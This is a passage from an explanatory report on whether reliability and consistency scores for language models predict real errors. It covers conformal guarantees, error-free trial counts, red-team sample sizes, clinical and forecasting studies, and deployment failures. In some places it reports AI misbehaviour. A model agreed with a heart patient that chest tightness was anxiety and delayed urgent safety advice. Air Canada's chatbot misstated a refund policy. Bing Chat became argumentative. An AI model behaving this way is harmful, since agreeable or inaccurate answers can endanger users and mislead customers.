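The result is very close to the accuracy of the most common answer, which is 0.94 in this example. With 500 questions, the two can differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Mouzouni acknowledges this but distinguishes the level from accuracy because it comes with a guarantee. The level doesn't measure calibration or faithfulness, or indicate which answers to accept.

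Mouzouni tested five models on up to five benchmarks. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with its accuracy on a separate set of questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Reliability level | Accuracy of most common answer on separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 408 | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 500 | 94.6% | 95.6% |
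| MMLU (general knowledge) | 500 | 83.4% | 79.8% |
| BigBench (film recommendations) | 125 | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82 | 69.9% | 64.6% |

The smaller GPT-4.1-nano got 89.8% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU. The mid-sized GPT-4.1-mini got 96.0% on GSM8K, 1.4 points above the full model, although according to the paper, less capable models within each family have lower levels. With 500 questions, that difference could easily be chance. All of these models are now old.

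### What the conformal guarantee promises

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers large enough to include a right one with a chosen probability. In Mouzouni's version, the evaluator ranks the model's answers to each checked question by how often the model gave them and records the rank of the first right answer. For a 90% target with 100 checked questions, the evaluator sorts the 100 ranks and takes the 91st smallest (101 × 0.9, rounded up). If that rank is 2, the system will return the model's two most common answers to each new question.

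This works because a new question from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the sorted list, so the chance that its right answer is among those returned is at least 91/101. The proof holds no matter how biased the model is. The reliability level is the highest target at which a set of one answer would have been enough.

But the proof requires the evaluator to choose the target before seeing the results, whereas the reliability level is calculated from those results. If the most common answer is right 90% of the time, a batch of 100 questions will give a level above 90% about 45% of the time, and a level of 93.1% or more about 12% of the time. Mouzouni calls the level a lower bound on how often the most common answer will be right, but this is true only on average over many batches.

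On MMLU and HumanEval, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the separate questions was 4 to 5 points below its reliability level. Chance can explain gaps of that size, but they are much larger than the paper's stated maximum of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 points for MMLU. A confidence bound would be more informative. If a model answers 94 of 100 questions correctly, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its accuracy is at least about 88.5%.

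The answer sets also missed their 90% target on three of the five benchmarks, containing a right answer for 84% of MMLU questions, 79% of BigBench questions and 71% of HumanEval questions. Mouzouni attributes this to questions the model couldn't solve, since the sets include only the model's own answers. For questions the model answered correctly at least once in 20 attempts, the sets contained a right answer at least 96% of the time. A company can't use that figure to decide what to trust, because it doesn't know in advance which questions the model can solve.

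Even with a target fixed in advance, the conformal guarantee holds only on average across batches of checked questions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the exact distribution of success rates across batches when no scores are tied. With 100 checked questions and a 90% target, about one batch in 20 produces sets that contain the right answer less than 85% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 checked questions for most purposes, at least ten times as many as Mouzouni suggests.

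The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Suppose nine in ten refund requests are simple, and the agent gets 99% of those right but only 45% of the disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is 93.6%, which would mislead a customer with a disputed request. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that, when the answer is a number, guaranteeing coverage for each individual question with finite sets requires further assumptions. The company can at least check a separate sample of disputed requests.

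Finally, the guarantee requires the new questions and the system to be like the ones the evaluator checked. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that guarantees of factual accuracy frequently failed when the checked questions came from a different source than the new ones. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing the temperature, or storing the model's parameters less precisely, could invalidate the guarantee even when the questions stayed the same.

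Other agents can have the same effect. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated a model while it answered alone, then showed it other agents' answers. When those agents all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%.

A company therefore has to repeat the check whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the tools. Mouzouni also warns that levels from public benchmarks won't apply to different kinds of questions. For example, GPT-4.1's 94.6% on school mathematics can't be used to predict how well it would handle refunds.

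### How many error-free runs are enough

Rare errors require much larger samples. If a system's true error rate is p, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n independent trials without an error. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Drug researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. After 300 error-free runs, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cause damage, uses the rule to estimate that showing a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred runs in each condition.

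Rabanser and colleagues put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. Showing that an agent meets it would take between 3,000 and 300,000 error-free trials. Showing an error rate of at most 1% takes 300 runs if none fail and about 470 if one does.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent. If an evaluator runs 30 tasks ten times each with no errors, and the agent behaves the same way every time, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results and the upper bound on the error rate is about 10%. The bound also assumes that reviewers catch every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading "no adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If reviewers catch only half of an agent's mistakes, 300 runs with no detected errors support a bound of 2%, not 1%.

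If a company uses a cut-off, only accepted answers count toward the sample it checks. At 40% coverage, it would need about 750 requests to get 300 accepted answers.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to an example safety test of 520 harmful requests. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of such requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520. A model with half that failure rate has a 77% chance, so a clean result barely distinguishes the two. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result is about 0.5%, and with a failure rate of 0.5% it is about 7%, so a clean result is much stronger evidence for the safer model.

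More targeted tests can help with rare failures. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws a harmful response from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. One attempt that produces no harmful response is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean responses in the test of a 0.1% failure rate against a 0.05% one. Such a procedure could help a company decide whether a model is safe enough to use, but it would not measure how often the model fails on ordinary requests.

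## Whether reliability scores predict errors in use

Once a company has deployed an agent, it can estimate the error rate by reviewing a sample of the agent's answers. A reliability score would be more useful earlier, when the company is still choosing a system, but only if it predicts how often each system will make errors in use. Researchers who compared consistency with errors got opposite results in medicine and forecasting.

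### What a good test needs

Researchers should choose the formula for the score before they see any errors. Someone who tries 20 unrelated formulas that predict nothing still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level.

The errors used to test a reliability score should come from different tasks than the score, and preferably from a different judge. If the same questions supply both the score and the errors, a faulty answer key can distort both and make them look related. A language model that judges both can also make them look related, because if it marks one model's writing style harshly, that model gets a worse score and more recorded errors.

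The score also has to add information beyond accuracy, which evaluators already measure. Across the 15 agents on the Princeton leaderboard, overall reliability has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy. If accuracy had a correlation of −0.8 with the error rate in use, a reliability score that contained no other useful information would still have a correlation of about −0.74 with that error rate (0.92 × −0.8). Despite this strong correlation, the score would not help a buyer who already knew the accuracy figures to predict errors any better.

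Separating the effects of these two measures, which have a correlation of 0.92, takes about 6.5 times as many models (1/(1 − 0.92²)) as it would if they were uncorrelated. The consistency part of the Princeton score has a correlation of only 0.54 with accuracy, so its multiplier is 1.4. Testing the components one at a time would therefore be much easier than testing the total.

Small samples also make it hard to tell how well reliability scores predict errors in use. A correlation of 0.6 across ten models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. Across 50 models, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.75. Asking each model more questions makes its figures more precise but doesn't enlarge the sample of models.

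A buyer wants to know which model will make fewer errors, while a user wants to know which of a model's answers are likely to be wrong. A score can help with one question and be useless for the other, so a study should test the score on each separately.

Error rates in use are also hard to measure. Twenty complaints would be far more worrying after 1,000 requests than after a million, but Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely include how often people used the system. Complaints also miss the errors that customers don't notice, so a study needs people to review a random sample of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 2% error rate and a 3% one, they would need to review about 3,800 answers per model.

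The choice of requests can also mislead. If a company sends its hardest requests to its best model, that model may have the highest error rate. Assigning requests at random would prevent this. Collections of known mistakes are easier to obtain than random samples, but they make whichever models the collectors used to find them look worse. The scored system also has to be the one customers use, with the same model, prompt and tools.

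### Self-consistency and clinical mistakes

The clinical part of Mancoridis and Hitzig's study meets several of these requirements. They compared how often a model confirms that its own output fits its instructions (self-consistency) with how often it repeated known medical mistakes from a separate dataset. The analysis controlled for accuracy on a medical exam.

The researchers chose 49 medical concepts, such as triage, epilepsy and bleeding risk. For each model and concept, they calculated the average chance-corrected score on twelve self-consistency tests, the accuracy on related questions from the MedQA exam, and the share of physician-validated mistakes that the model repeated. A mistake that involved several concepts counted as a fraction of a mistake for each. This gave 440 model–concept pairs, which they analysed with the formula

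log(Y/(1 − Y)) = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × self-consistency

where Y is the expected share of mistakes repeated. The estimate of β₂ was 1.116, so more self-consistent models repeated more mistakes. For a model that repeats 70% of the mistakes, a rise of 0.3 in self-consistency would go with an increase to about 77%. Higher exam accuracy went with fewer mistakes, as one would expect.

Pairs that share a model or a concept tend to resemble each other, so 440 pairs contain much less information than 440 independent results. When Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for both kinds of resemblance, the p-value for self-consistency was 0.036. This calculation works best with many models, and the clinical data probably covered only nine. One appendix gives ten, the number in the study as a whole, but another says the researchers dropped Gemini 3 Pro because access to it had ended. Nine models and 49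 concepts would also make 441 pairs, one more than the 440 analyzed. A common adjustment for so few models would raise the p-value to about 0.07.

The link disappeared when the researchers gave each model its own baseline, with the coefficient falling to 0.147 (p = 0.66). Within a single model, self-consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model would do badly on that concept, so a user couldn't rely on it to decide which medical topics need more checking.

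Such a link may still exist. The 95% confidence interval for the within-model coefficient runs from about −0.5 to 0.8. There is little data for individual concepts, and about a third of the pairs are based on the equivalent of one mistake or less. The self-consistency scores are also noisy. Their standard deviation across pairs is 0.21, and it would be about 0.19 even if the twelve tests were unrelated.

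The result between models also depends heavily on one test, in which the model gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then says whether the reasoning is incomplete. Without that test, the coefficient falls to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Removing any one of three other tests also raises the p-value above 0.05, but no higher than about 0.08.

Mancoridis and Hitzig connect the incomplete-reasoning test with a common failure in triage, in which a model gives broadly correct advice but omits urgent warnings. This connection is hard to interpret because the test gives a model credit for recognising that its reasoning is incomplete. In one of their examples, GPT-5 gave a fairly full explanation for a knee diagnosis and then denied that it was incomplete. The test counted this as inconsistent, so a model may lose points for explaining its answer fully.

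The researchers' caution about models that tend to say "yes" also applies here, because that tendency would raise a model's self-consistency score and might also lead it to agree with a patient's own explanation. In one clinical scenario, a patient with heart disease and chest tightness asked whether the cause was really anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety and suggested considering emergency care if they got worse. The validated mistake was that the model delayed giving urgent safety instructions.

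The study gives a good reason not to treat self-consistency as evidence that a model is safe to use in medicine. It is much weaker evidence that self-consistent models make more mistakes in general. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe the analysis as observational and say it measures vulnerability to a particular set of mistakes rather than an overall error rate.

### Where the clinical mistakes came from

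The set of mistakes came from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). In its simulated conversations, one language model played the patient and another the doctor, and two judges, both running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for mistakes. In one conversation, the doctor model recommended an antidepressant and said there were no major interactions, although the patient was taking ibuprofen and combining the two raises the risk of bleeding.

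This produced 7,010 mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned each one into a single question designed to trigger the same error. The researchers put these questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the 3,390 mistakes that at least one model repeated. If neither model repeated a mistake, the procedure could generate a harder version of the question and try again. Medical experts reviewed 299 of the mistakes and confirmed 215, including a few duplicates.

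The experts checked that each mistake was real and each scenario was realistic. Proniakin and colleagues then tested twelve models. A language model, rather than the experts, judged whether each answer repeated the mistake, with no partial credit. GPT-5.2 did best, with 53% correct, and Mistral Large did worst, with 13%.

These percentages are weak evidence of how often the models would make mistakes with patients, because the questions are ones that leading models had already failed. The selection may also have affected the comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two models used to choose the questions, got 20% right, and Proniakin and colleagues suggest that this role might explain its low score. But GPT-5, the other model used, got 44%.

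### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

Work on forecasting has found the opposite pattern. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared violations of probability rules with Brier scores for forecasters built from eight language models. One set of questions came from forecasting sites and the other from news articles, and all were about events that took place after the models' training data ended. The table shows the correlations between the Brier score and the betting measure of inconsistency described earlier. A positive number means that forecasters with more violations were less accurate.

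| Measure | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P, then Q if P happens, compared with both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite should add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases should get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on the MMLU exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last two rows provide a rough version of the comparison with accuracy that a good test needs. Combined violations predicted forecasting errors slightly better than exam errors did. With a second measure of inconsistency, based on the noise expected from a forecaster that samples possible outcomes, the combined correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.66. But the paper doesn't report how much measuring consistency would improve predictions for someone who already knew the exam results.

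The correlations for single checks need more caution because there are 40 of them, from ten checks, two measures and two sets of questions, and the highest will partly reflect luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the results of the conditional probability rules, which did well on both sets. The paper also cautions that it tested a limited range of forecasters. The researchers built the related questions from the same kinds of events that they used to measure accuracy, so the study doesn't show that consistency on one subject predicts accuracy on another.

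Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found an even closer relationship among 15 models. For 100 combinations of a stock and a date, each model gave probabilities for 14 related events, such as the next day's return falling within a given range. The researchers calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. Average profits ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked for the most coherent model to 20% for the least. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

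Some of this relationship is built in, because both measures are calculated from the same forecasts. If a model gives a 60% chance to an event and also to its opposite, its average Brier score on the two will be 0.26 whatever happens. Changing both forecasts to 50% would always improve the score to 0.25. Some of the models may also have seen the stock returns in training. A model that had memorised them would be perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent.

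The results also depended on the prompt. In further tests on one model, irrelevant details in the prompt could make its forecasts about ten times as incoherent. A score from a clean test prompt may therefore not apply to the messier requests people make in practice.

Consistency can also help find errors within a single model. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models problems with exact answers. In one type of problem, a model reads reports about a claim, along with each source's past record, and gives the probability that the claim is true. In separate conversations, it gives the probability that a particular source is careful, and the probability that the claim is true in each case, if that source is careful and if it is careless. By the rules of probability, the answers from the separate conversations should combine to match the direct answer.

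In every model, the direct answer tended to have a larger error when it was further from the combined answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with large gaps had average errors 2.2 to 4.8 times those of answers with very small gaps. Models with smaller average gaps were also generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across the seven models, calculated from Potash's published averages.

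Potash points out that part of this link is arithmetic too, since two answers can't be far apart unless at least one of them is far from the truth. The gap can still help a user decide which answers to check, because measuring it requires no answer key. But it doesn't show which answer is wrong. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had a large gap, the direct answer was usually further from the truth. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the combined answer was further off on average. The gap also gave few warnings for the best models, since GPT-6.1 Sol had only two large gaps in 130 cases and Claude Opus 5.5 had four.

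Easy checks may not distinguish between models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether forecasts followed simple logical order, for example by giving bitcoin at least as high a chance of passing $200,000 as of passing $220,000. It also tested forecasts for sets of outcomes where exactly one could occur. Most models did very well on both tests, and a score that barely varies can't predict differences in accuracy.

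### Making forecasts more consistent

If inconsistency caused inaccuracy, repairing it should make forecasts more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tried such a repair by replacing a model's forecasts with the coherent ones that a trader would bet on. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

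*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of repairing forecasts from GPT-5.1, which could search the news. Each question came with related questions, such as its opposite. The percentages show changes from the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Repair | Brier score | Violations of rules that forecasts must add up to 1 |
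|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Move to the nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |

The first two repairs removed every violation, but one made the forecasts less accurate and the other more accurate. The trained model produced the most accurate forecasts, although it left some violations in place. It used the original forecaster's written reasoning as well as the probabilities, and without that reasoning its improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helped it judge which of two conflicting forecasts had better support, which consistency rules can't show.

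### Why both findings can hold

A consistency check detects disagreement between answers but misses any error they share. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30%. One model gives 60% for rain and 40% for no rain, which add up to 100%, but each is wrong by 30 points. Another gives 35% and 75%, which add up to 110%, but each is wrong by only 5 points. *Probability Contracts* (2026) therefore measures disagreement and shared error separately, using problems with exact answers.

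Consistency predicts accuracy well when models differ mainly in how much their own answers conflict. This seems to be true in the forecasting studies, which count every forecast on a set of questions, including careless ones. The set of clinical mistakes favours errors that models share, because it includes a mistake only if it occurred in a conversation and then again when GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a separate question. One-off slips, which consistency checks are best at catching, were likely to be left out.

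The studies also measured different things. The forecasting checks compare numbers that follow from one another, and a model can't pass them simply by saying "yes". The clinical analysis controlled for exam accuracy, whereas most of the forecasting correlations don't separate consistency from general ability. Better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which could produce a high correlation even if coherence added no information beyond general ability.

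Violations of probability rules are a reasonable early guide for choosing a forecasting system while the outcomes are still unknown. The same evidence doesn't justify choosing a medical assistant because its answers are consistent with each other.

### Evidence from deployment

Rabanser and colleagues discuss real failures in an appendix to their paper on the Princeton score. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which was against the airline's policy. The airline refused to refund him, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues argue that calibration measures would have shown that the chatbot's confidence didn't match its accuracy. Their other main example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became argumentative or declared affection for users in some long conversations. They say consistency measures would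 have detected this instability.

These cases illustrate why reliability matters, but they don't test whether reliability scores predict errors. The researchers had no scores for either system, chose the cases because something had gone wrong, and didn't compare the systems with similar ones that worked well. The Princeton measures also might not have detected both failures. A chatbot that gave every customer the same wrong refund policy would be perfectly consistent. Bing Chat's behaviour changed during a single conversation, while the Princeton outcome measure compares separate runs of the same task.

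Other work makes tests more realistic without measuring errors in use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) tests agents under "production-like" conditions, with reworded requests and failing tools. It argues that benchmarks based on single runs overestimate how reliable agents are in production, and cites a τ-bench result in which agents with 60% accuracy might be consistent over several trials only 25% of the time. But τ-bench is a simulation, so although this result shows that single runs can mislead, it doesn't show that repeated runs predict what happens with real customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that real-world use in fields such as medicine reveals limitations that benchmarks miss. This is a reason to test scores against real use, but it doesn't identify a score that predicts errors there.

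A limited search of research papers found no study that compared composite reliability scores, or calibration or faithfulness scores alone, with error rates in production, clinical care, coding or customer service. Researchers have used cases with known answers to test whether faithfulness metrics detect unfaithful reasoning, but those tests don't show whether models with better scores make fewer errors in use. The search may have missed relevant studies, and companies may have run comparisons that they haven't published.

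A single company would struggle to fill this gap for comparisons between models. If it compared four models, the correlation between score and error rate would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Several companies would have to pool results from many systems, using the same definition of an error.

A single company could more easily test whether a measure predicts which answers are wrong. It could record the agent's confidence in each answer and whether repeated runs agree, then have people review a random sample of answers without seeing either measurement. With a few thousand reviewed answers, it could check whether low confidence or disagreement predicts errors, and whether it does so better than knowing which kinds of request are difficult.
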